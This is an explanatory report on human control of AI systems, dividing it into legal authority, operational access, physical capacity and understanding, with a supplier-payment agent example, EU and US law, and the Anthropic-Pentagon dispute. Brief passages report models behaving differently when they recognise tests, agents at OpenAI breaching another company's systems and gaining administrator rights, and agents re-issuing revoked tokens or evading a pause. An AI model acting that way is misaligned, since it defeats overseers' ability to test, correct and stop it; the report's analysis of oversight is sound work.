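# Human control of AI split into legal authority, operational access, physical capacity and understanding

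## What it means to control an AI system, and the four layers

Human control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability of identifiable people to direct, correct or stop the system in time to change the outcome. This report divides control into four layers: legal authority, operational access, physical capacity and understanding. Stopping a running system requires all four. A contract, a statute or a job title gives someone the authority to order the stop, and a login gives them the access to enter the order. Physical capacity means that the machines respond to the order. Before any of this, someone has to understand that the system is doing something it should not. The division is an analytical tool that draws on several bodies of work and is not an established taxonomy.

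Much of the recent debate concerns the absence of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announces a brief that defines loss of control as the state in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts autonomously. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. Their brief examines an incident in summer 2026 in which AI agents under test at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The word "reliably" sets a high standard, which a stop procedure that works only most of the time does not meet.

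*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control from the developer's perspective, as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. A developer who cannot foresee a system's behaviour but can shut it off within seconds has lost control by this definition, but arguably not by the panel's. The term also covers cases short of catastrophe. The paper reports a scale that ranks cases by their severity and by how hard the consequences are to interrupt. It runs from deviation, which is low on both, through bounded loss of control, which is severe but easy to interrupt, to strict loss of control, which is high on both.

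### Models, systems and agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives workable definitions of the basic terms, though it warns that other authors use them differently. An AI model is a program, often trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An agent is an AI system that, with little or no human oversight, plans and carries out multi-step tasks, adapts along the way and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, using websites or delegating work to other agents.

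A model's weights are the stored numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so control over one running system does not automatically extend to other copies. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify.

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system can do, or tends to do. Developers use evaluations to make major decisions, including whether to release a model, but some recent models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude 4.6 as an example. Outside testers at Apollo Research found so much of this awareness in the model that they concluded their evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment, meaning the match between its behaviour and what its makers intend.

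### The four layers

Authority is the recognised right, based on law, contract or office, to give orders about the system. It depends on documents and on other people's acceptance of them, so it can change hands, for example through a board resolution, without any change to the machine.

Access is the set of credentials, permissions and interfaces a person uses to carry out an order, such as a password, an administrator role or a console with a pause button. Access is exclusive when nobody else, including the AI system, can use, remove or override it.

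Capacity to act is the means to make an order take effect on the machines, networks and copies where the system runs. It is easy to confuse with access, which is the ability to get the console to accept a command, whereas capacity concerns what happens on the servers after that.

Understanding is knowing enough about the system and its situation to choose the right command in time. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, allow an overseer to be unsure of some things and ignorant of others, as long as they know what their task requires. That will usually include what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what each intervention would do.

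### A payment agent at 2 a.m.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices as they arrive, matches each to a purchase order and instructs the company's bank to send the money. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a faulty update to the supplier file puts the wrong account numbers next to suppliers' names, and the agent begins to pay strangers, using the correct amounts and invoice references.

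When all four layers work, the company loses very little. An alert wakes the engineer on call, who opens three of the transfers, compares the account numbers with last month's and sees the problem. Company rules let whoever is on call suspend payments. She logs in and presses pause, and the agent stops on every server where it runs. The bank, which holds overnight transfers until six, cancels the batch at her request. If just one layer were missing, the outcome would be different.

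When the engineer lacks only authority, the alert, the login and the pause button all work, but the finance director must approve any suspension of supplier payments, because late payment brings penalties. The director's phone is off. The software would let the engineer pause the payments, and she holds back only because the decision is not hers. The money keeps going out until the director wakes at seven. A bolder colleague would have pressed the button and explained himself later. The person with the information would then have made the decision in practice, whatever the rules said. Economists describe this as the difference between formal and real authority.

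In the next case, the director has a phone again but the company lacks a login. The order to halt comes within minutes, but only an administrator account can pause the agent, and the one employee with the password is on a long flight. The servers would carry out the command if anyone present could send it. A less obvious problem arises when the company has access but others have it too. The engineer logs in and pauses the agent, and five minutes later it is restarted by a scheduling program that has its own credentials and is set up to keep services running. If the agent's own permissions allowed it to restart itself, the company would share control over whether the agent runs with the agent itself.

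A failure of capacity can look like success from the console. For example, an operator receives an order to pause an agent, logs in, sends the command and sees "paused" on the screen. But the command has reached only one of two servers, and a second copy of the agent, which someone started on Friday to clear a month-end backlog, is still running. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to influence a system "pseudo-options", and they give a malfunctioning stop button as an example.

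Pausing the agent may not stop payments that are already on their way. If the bank settles transfers at once and can only ask the receiving banks to return the money, the pause button stops the agent but doesn't reverse its transfers. The company then needs control over the agent's effects, which are in somebody else's system. Sterz and colleagues accordingly ask for power over a system "and its effects". In some settings, control over the effects is enough. For example, an admissions committee that can disregard an AI tool's recommendation may not need to switch the tool off.

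Control can also fail for lack of understanding, even when the other three layers are in place. Suppose nobody notices the fault. The monitoring dashboard tracks the number of transfers and their total value, and both look normal for a Sunday, so no alert goes out. The company learns of the fault on Tuesday, when a supplier calls to ask for its money. Understanding also requires diagnosing the fault correctly. An engineer who sees that payments have not arrived may wrongly conclude that the bank dropped them and tell the agent to send them all again. She has the authority, the access and a system that responds at once, but her instruction doubles the loss because she has misunderstood the fault.

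By Tuesday afternoon each of these companies could show an auditor a valid rule, a working login, a functioning switch and a full account of the error, but none of them had all four at 2 a.m. The definition of control therefore includes time. Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure can remove a person's power to act as well as their chance to think, because they may not manage to press the button if the option to override lasts a split second.

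Each layer also has to cover the specific order being given. Pausing the agent, capping the size of its transfers and correcting the supplier file are separate orders, so an engineer may have the right and the permissions to pause the agent but not to correct the file.

The same company could use three kinds of safeguard. Deployment controls are the rules, permissions, monitoring and stop procedures that a developer or user puts around a running system. Here they might include a limit on the size of each transfer, human approval for any new account number and a written procedure for the engineer on call. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without obstructing it. A corrigible payment agent leaves the remaining invoices unpaid when told to pause, and does not hand them to another program to meet its deadline. Scalable oversight refers to methods that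 help a weaker judge evaluate the work of a more capable AI system. The company might have a second AI system review the night's transfers and show a human auditor the ten most suspicious, with reasons the auditor can check.

### Where the split comes from

No single source establishes the four-way split. Legislators have begun to separate parts of it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers of certain powerful systems to retain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Researchers have made finer distinctions, though they divide control in different ways.

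The separation of authority from ability comes from work on human-machine systems. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, take over a rule from Flemisch and colleagues that puts three quantities in order:

ability to control ≥ authority to control ≥ responsibility

In other words, people should be held responsible only for what they have authority over, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A driver who has the final say over a fully autonomous car but has lost track of the road breaks this rule, because they have authority without the ability to control the car. Ability in this account includes perceiving, deciding and acting, along with the tools and time to do so, so it covers every layer except legal authority.

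Sterz and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective at reducing risk when that person has causal power (being able to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (being able to decide on an action and follow through) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). Authority is not one of these four conditions, though it appears in their working definition of oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, which Sterz and colleagues interpret as a requirement for epistemic access and causal power.

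Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe three abilities people need when they delegate tasks to AI systems. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do, instruction is the ability to tell it what it should do, and control is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. They acknowledge that pulling the plug, an example of control, could also be described as an instruction, but one that can override all the others. The closest they come to discussing legal authority is a remark that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner and are not easy to shut down by legitimate means.

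*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight by timing and organisational level. Control is operational and takes place before or during a system's operation, while oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. By this distinction, the engineer's pause on Sunday is control and the auditor's review on Tuesday is oversight. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can prevent a failure only if some means of control is available, and that it means little unless the overseer understands the system.

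*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It lists four aspects: setting and resetting goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; "requisite variety", a cybernetics term for having enough capacity to counter any disturbance from the environment; and sufficient alignment between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

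Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, sorts controls by where they apply, in a stack of ten layers from physical infrastructure to societal governance. The lowest four cover hardware, software and model architecture. The middle three cover the model's training, behaviour and internal structure, and the top three combine technical measures with human institutions. These layers are places to intervene, while authority, access, capacity and understanding are what a person needs to intervene, so work at a single level of Perrier's stack may require all four.

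The matches in the table are approximate, and none of these authors draws them.

| Scheme | Authority | Access | Capacity to act | Understanding | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemisch and colleagues, as in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Authority | Ability | Ability | Ability | Responsibility |
| Sterz and colleagues | Only in the definition of oversight | Causal power | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control, fitting intentions |
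| Critch and Krueger | No equivalent | Instruction, part of control | Control | Comprehension | Knowing how to express what one wants |
| Manheim and Homewood | Oversight, as governance | Control | Control | A precondition of oversight | Review after the fact |
| Chin and colleagues | Goal-setting, in part | Intervention | Intervention, requisite variety | Sensing and deciding | Most of goal-setting, goal alignment |
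| Perrier | Top layers, in part | System software | Physical infrastructure | Middle layers, in part | Model design and training |

Motivation is the most obvious omission from the four layers. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, argue that work on oversight has generally neglected it. In four workshops, they gave people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often resorted to checking every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Workshops on that scale cannot show how often discouraged overseers let errors through, but they illustrate how it might happen. The four layers describe what a person is able to do, so an engineer could have all four and still leave an agent running after deciding that the matter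 can wait until morning.

Goal-setting falls outside this sense of control for a different reason. Chin and colleagues define control by whether people can still get what they set out to get, which does not require control over AI systems. If the company dismissed its accounts staff when it bought the payment agent, it could have every layer in place and be able to halt the agent on any night, but have no way of paying its suppliers the next morning. The company would then control its agent, in the sense of being able to direct, correct or stop it, but by Chin and colleagues' definition it would have lost control of its payments.

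## Legal authority to direct or stop an AI system

In one version of the payment example, the engineer found the fault within minutes but left the agent running because, under company rules, only the finance director could decide to suspend payments. Rules like these can put a person in several legal positions. The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld set out a standard vocabulary for these positions in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). Three of his terms are relevant to the control of AI: duty, power and immunity.

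A duty is something a person must do, or must not do, because somebody else has a claim to it. A power is the ability to change legal positions by one's own act. An employer who dismisses a worker ends the worker's duty to turn up and the employer's own duty to pay wages. An immunity is protection against another person's power, such as a judge has when the government cannot dismiss them.

The engineer's contract may oblige her to watch the agent overnight, which is a duty. If company rules also let her suspend payments, she has a power, because her colleagues must carry out her order. If the finance director can neither cancel that order nor dismiss her for giving it, she also has an immunity. A power to stop the agent is much less useful if her manager can revoke it in the middle of an incident. She could easily have the duty alone, just as an outside auditor normally has a duty to examine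 the agent but no power over it. The board has power over every system the company runs, but it is not available overnight to use it.

Powers also differ in what happens when the holder does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who acts as a gate, whose approval the system needs to produce a decision, from one who acts as a switch, able to veto or change a decision that otherwise takes effect. They regard this as a difference in kind, whereas older scales of automation treat it as one more step. If every payment needed the director's approval, payments would stop while his phone was off. In the example, the suspension needed his approval, so payments continued when he didn't respond.

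### The oversight articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight mainly in Articles 14 and 26. Both apply only to "high-risk" systems, which either have certain listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or form part of regulated products. An agent that pays suppliers would probably fall outside both groups, and its owner would then owe none of the duties in these articles.

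Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that fit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build these measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

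- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The first three items concern understanding. The other two concern access and also capacity, because the system has to stop. None of them gives anyone a legal power, because the article requires the provider to supply the stop button but does not specify who may press it. The article requires human confirmation before action in one case: a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Police,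 migration, border and asylum uses are exempt where this requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article requires the employer to grant this authority but does not grant it directly. If a hospital appoints a nurse to oversee a high-risk triage system but leaves every decision about the system to its IT department, the hospital has broken the law, but the nurse still has no authority to order a stop. Deployers also remain free to organise their own resources, so the overseer's authority depends largely on how the employer defines the role. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves compliance.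 Such a chart may not show which orders the overseer can give.

Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use of a system and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator if the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to its instructions. This duty falls on the organisation, so someone inside it still needs the power to carry it out.

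None of these duties applies yet. Most were originally due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The postponement did not change the central wording. The Commission's page shows no amendment to Article 14, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, has the duty to appoint overseers in its earlier form.

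The rules cover systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and run it for years without an Article 14 stop button, if its design does not change significantly.

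Public officials have powers of their own under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 83* page covers formal faults in high-risk systems, such as missing registration or technical documentation. If the provider does not correct the fault in time, the national authority must restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system. For general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and agents, the European Commission's *Article 93* page says the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply. The request therefore exposes the provider to a penalty it did not face before, which makes it an exercise of power in Hohfeld's sense. But the Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments from it. This procedure is better suited to a model with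 a persistent defect than to an agent that must be stopped immediately.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two best-known American state laws on frontier models (the most capable and expensive ones) contain no equivalent of the Commission's request. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, produce transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who report violations, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. From January 2027, it requires developers to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on risk management and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

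| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Required of large developers |
| Serious incidents reported to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
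| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Express power for an official to halt a model | None | None |

Both legislatures considered stronger rules. A California Assembly committee describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to build in the ability to shut it down completely. In New York, the version that lawmakers passed in 2025 prohibited releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the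 bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendments replaced the whole article with one modelled on California's law.

The California and New York laws each state a purpose that matches their contents. *California SB 53* (2025) declares the Legislature's intent to create more transparency and adds that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. New York's amended act, as posted on the State Senate site, repeats that sentence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) uses the same terms to describe a third law, in Illinois, citing transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

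The powers of New York officials are to make rules and to punish violations. The Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Older state law also lets the attorney general ask a court to forbid repeated illegal conduct by a business. If a developer had failed to publish its framework, the court would most naturally order it to do so.

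If a developer's published framework says it will withhold a model under certain conditions, the law requires it to do so. But the developer chooses the conditions and can revise them. Several current proposals, including the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, would give officials direct power to intervene.

### Building, checking and stopping in different hands

Developers could create a power to stop AI systems without waiting for a statute, but Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that developers have not done so. They distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and find that different parties hold these with no structure connecting them. Companies build models and decide what to release. Independent evaluators can examine a model and issue warnings but cannot halt anything, and governments can regulate only within their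 own borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no leading laboratory that has described who outside the company could stop anything.

Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and it cites bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that bank supervisors rely on three things missing from this plan. First, the bank does not pay its supervisor. Second, everyone knows in advance how the supervisor's measures escalate, from a question to a warning to an order. Third, the supervisor can ultimately act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Evaluators under Anthropic's plan have permission to look around, while a bank supervisor also has the power to intervene and a partial immunity that comes from being paid independently.

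Rosenbacke and colleagues propose putting a supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a pooled fund. The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions: training runs above a set amount of computing, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. A contract would be enough to begin with, though Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work abroad, and that a lasting arrangement needs legislation.

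Authority that exists on paper may not work in practice, so they set a standard of proof. A company that says it can stop its systems should name the person who decides, give the date the arrangement took effect and publish a number that outsiders can check. It should also point to a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. Until then, they consider the authority to stop "a claim, not a fact". A high number of stops does not prove good control, since it may reflect poor work earlier in the process. They give more weight to how many decisions changed after someone objected.

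This standard is the most useful part of the paper because it applies equally to a statute, a contract and a job description. The evidence for the proposed supervisor is weaker. FINMA, the Swiss authority that supervised Credit Suisse, had broad legal powers. It voiced concerns for years and used many of those powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this case and concede that none of the theories they draw on shows that their measures would work. Three of the paper's four authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

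### Authority drift

Practical decision power can also move gradually to AI systems or outside providers without anyone explicitly choosing to give up control. Arthur Sidney of The Sidney Group calls this "authority drift" in the paper *Who Can Stop the Machine?*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026).

Suppose the finance director at first approves every new supplier by hand. After some months, when the approvals have become routine, the software vendor ships an update that lets the agent add any supplier resembling an existing one, and the director receives a weekly list instead. The company rules still name the director, and no board minute records a change. But in Baum and Laux's terms, the director has gone from gate to switch, and the vendor's default settings now largely determine which suppliers are added.

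Sidney's remedy is a six-part test: authority, intervention authority, accountability, runtime governance, coordination and public legitimacy. Several bodies may share authority, as long as someone can trace a path from the evidence to a decision and from the decision to an action that others must carry out. He also asks that people keep their capacity to intervene as systems and vendors change, since a check made only at purchase would miss the director's case.

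Standing instructions can cause drift because an agent keeps carrying them out after the person who gave them has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the agent stores the instruction but not the purpose. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work, while just a fifth had a procedure for taking agents out of service. The survey was run for a seller of control tools, so its figures are only a rough guide. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date, when the agent stops unless somebody renews it.

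### Responsibility without power

A named overseer may still be unable to act. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in an automated process does not amount to meaningful involvement. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that a reviewer needs genuine permission, and the practical power, to act on an independent judgement in the time available. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), an opinion piece, describes companies that dismiss senior staff and then hire them back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them, but it gives no figures for how common this is. Such a contractor may have the expertise to see a fault but little protection after ordering a halt that costs the client money.

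A person with legal authority over an AI system but little control over it may also take the blame when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure in an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

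One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the command to close had been sent. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the early blame fell on them for this serious mistake, although the designers had given them a misleading display.

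In Hohfeld's terms, a person in a moral crumple zone has a duty to prevent harm but no power to do so. An overseer named under Article 26 could be in this position if the employer names them without giving them authority. The public records that Rosenbacke and colleagues want for every major decision carry a similar risk, because naming one owner can hide the part that others played. They try to limit this risk by recording who supplied the evidence and who objected, and by judging the decision on what its maker knew at the time. They also want the protection that Toyota gives its assembly workers, any of whom can pull a cord to stop the line without being punished, which amounts to a power combined with an immunity.

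### How far legal duties can supply the other layers

Defenders of regulation can reply that legal authority is more than one layer among four, because a legislature can use it to create the other three. Article 14, for example, requires providers to build in a way to interrupt the system, which customers might never have thought to ask for. Article 26 requires deployers to train their overseers and to keep the system's logs for at least six months if they control them. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, which gives officials a source of information that the developer does not control.

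The law can also make refusal expensive. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, which is the Commission's AI regulator, can impose periodic penalties on companies under its supervision that resist an investigation, an inspection, a demand for information or an order to correct a fault. The penalties can reach 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Private agreements have worked similarly. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house inspected any member rumoured to be in trouble, published the results and suspended or expelled banks that did not pass.

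The reply is convincing for a company that is within a regulator's reach and has months to comply, since legal pressure can make it provide logins, logs, training and stop buttons. The reply is weaker in an emergency, when the answer to a demand for information arrives long after the money has gone. It is also weaker where nobody knows how to build oversight measures, because Article 14 requires providers to build them into a system only when that is technically feasible. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their own proposals have this limit, because a named person cannot stop what they cannot see or shut down a system built to resist shutdown.

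## Operational access to the system's controls

An order to stop an AI system has no effect until somebody enters it. Organisations usually grant the access to do so one action at a time. Five actions matter most for control:

- pausing a run, which halts one job and leaves everything else in place
- revoking a credential, such as a password or key, so that the agent can no longer reach the system it opens
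- changing the model version, either to a newer model or back to an older one that behaved better
- reading the logs, which record what the agent received and what it did
- retraining, which alters the weights and so the model's behaviour in every later run

A customer's engineer can usually pause a run but not retrain the model, and an outside evaluator working at a laboratory may only be able to read logs.

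### Who can take each action

Who can operate an AI system's controls depends largely on where the model runs. A developer can host the model and sell access to it over the internet, supply a copy that runs inside a customer's isolated network, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

| Action | Hosted by the developer | Copy in a customer's isolated network | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
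| Pause a run | Customer, for its own jobs; developer, for any job | Customer and its contractors | Whoever runs the copy |
| Revoke a credential | Customer, for its own systems; developer, for the model | Customer and its contractors | Owners of the systems the agent uses |
| Change the model version | Developer; customer chooses from the versions on offer | Developer supplies a version; customer decides whether to install it | Whoever runs the copy |
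| Read the logs | Developer and customer, each in part | Customer and its contractors | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep logs |
| Retrain | Developer | Developer, but only for the next version | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware |

The middle column follows the arrangement between the AI company Anthropic and the US military, as described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Other contracts could divide the actions differently. The order also shows that a developer can lose oversight of a model that leaves its servers. The commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The version for national security customers has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor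 cannot affect what the model does.

With a hosted model, either the provider or the customer can stop the work. That helps in an emergency, but it is a risk for a customer whose work must not be interrupted. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer perform any of the five actions on other people's copies, and it cannot take the weights back. Revocation is a partial exception, because a system's owner can still deny an agent access. A bank, for example, can shut out an agent that runs on published weights even if it does not know where the agent is running.

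### What credentials an agent holds

Agents need their own access. The payment agent from the earlier example would have a key to the model, an account on the invoice mailbox, permission to read the supplier file and a token that the bank accepts as proof that an instruction comes from the company. A different system issues each of these, and each can have its own limits. The bank token might allow transfers but not changes to account details, cap each transfer at €10,000 and expire after a day.

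The company could instead write the €10,000 limit into the agent's instructions, but that works only if the model follows them, whereas a bank that refuses larger transfers made with that token enforces the limit whatever the model does.

The difference matters more when agents delegate to one another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They write that safety training and system instructions set this range in current AI systems, and that the model complies with any request inside it. If one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a small misunderstanding at the top of the chain can reach the bottom because no agent questions it. Their paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, proposes that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a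 person to confirm them. Such agents would catch some errors, but a cap at the bank works even when no agent asks.

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that tasks with irreversible effects, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, need stricter limits than reversible ones. The company could give the agent a credential that prepares payments and reserve the one that releases them for a person. How well this works depends on how many requests that person has to approve. Managers have long asked how many workers one supervisor can handle, and Tomašev and colleagues similarly ask how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They say the answer depends on the task and give no number.

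### Revocation and exclusive access

To revoke a credential, an administrator marks it as invalid in the system that issued it, and the system should then refuse the next request that uses it. The administrator has to revoke each credential separately, such as a mailbox account or a bank token, and so has to know that each one exists. Some systems accept a token without checking with the issuer, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires, which is one reason to make tokens expire quickly. An agent may also keep access through a helper agent that it gave its token to, or through a new account that it used its permissions to create. Revocation does not reverse payments already sent.

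Suppose the engineer revokes the bank token but the agent has permission to request new ones. The agent requests another and continues making payments. It need not be resisting her, since ordinary software renews expired tokens automatically. She can change the system's controls, but other programs can too, so her order lasts only until one of them reverses it. An agent with administrator rights, which agents at OpenAI gained in 2026, could even delete her account.

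The usual remedy is to keep the power to issue and revoke credentials in a system where the agent has no account. Several people on a rota can share this power, so that control doesn't depend on one employee who may be unreachable on a long flight. Nobody outside the group should have it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Organisations can also disagree about who has access. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, partly because officials feared that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do this.

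The military had used special versions of the model, called Claude Gov, since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. The usage policy for this work allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the California court, the Department raised no security concern about these limits at the time. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

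That autumn, the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

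Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but required it to keep serving the Department for up to six months. Newsday reports that the Department cancelled the $200 million agreement and that OpenAI agreed to supply its technology to the military.

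The government's reasons come mainly from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the Department would be operating a black box that a hostile party controlled and that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role.

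Michael's other evidence was a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Media reports in the case file connect the conversation to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use.

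### No login, no view and no kill switch

Because Hegseth had invoked two statutes, Anthropic filed challenges on 9 March in both a federal trial court in California and the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). In an emergency motion in Washington on 11 March, Anthropic argued that the Department had denied it due process and punished it for speaking about AI safety. It also pointed to the contradiction in banning Claude as a danger while demanding six more months of its use, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

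The California court temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. It said Michael's memorandum did not explain why the Department thought Anthropic had "privileged access" or "backdoors". The D.C. Circuit refused a similar request on 8 April, but it asked both sides to explain how Claude operates after the Department deploys it.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, states that under existing arrangements, once Claude is running in the Department's classified systems, Anthropic cannot access the model or see how anyone uses it. According to the brief, the company has no back door, remote "kill switch" or other technical means to disable or alter the model, and it cannot access the software that monitors the model. The usage policy is only a contractual limit, which Anthropic has no ability to enforce.

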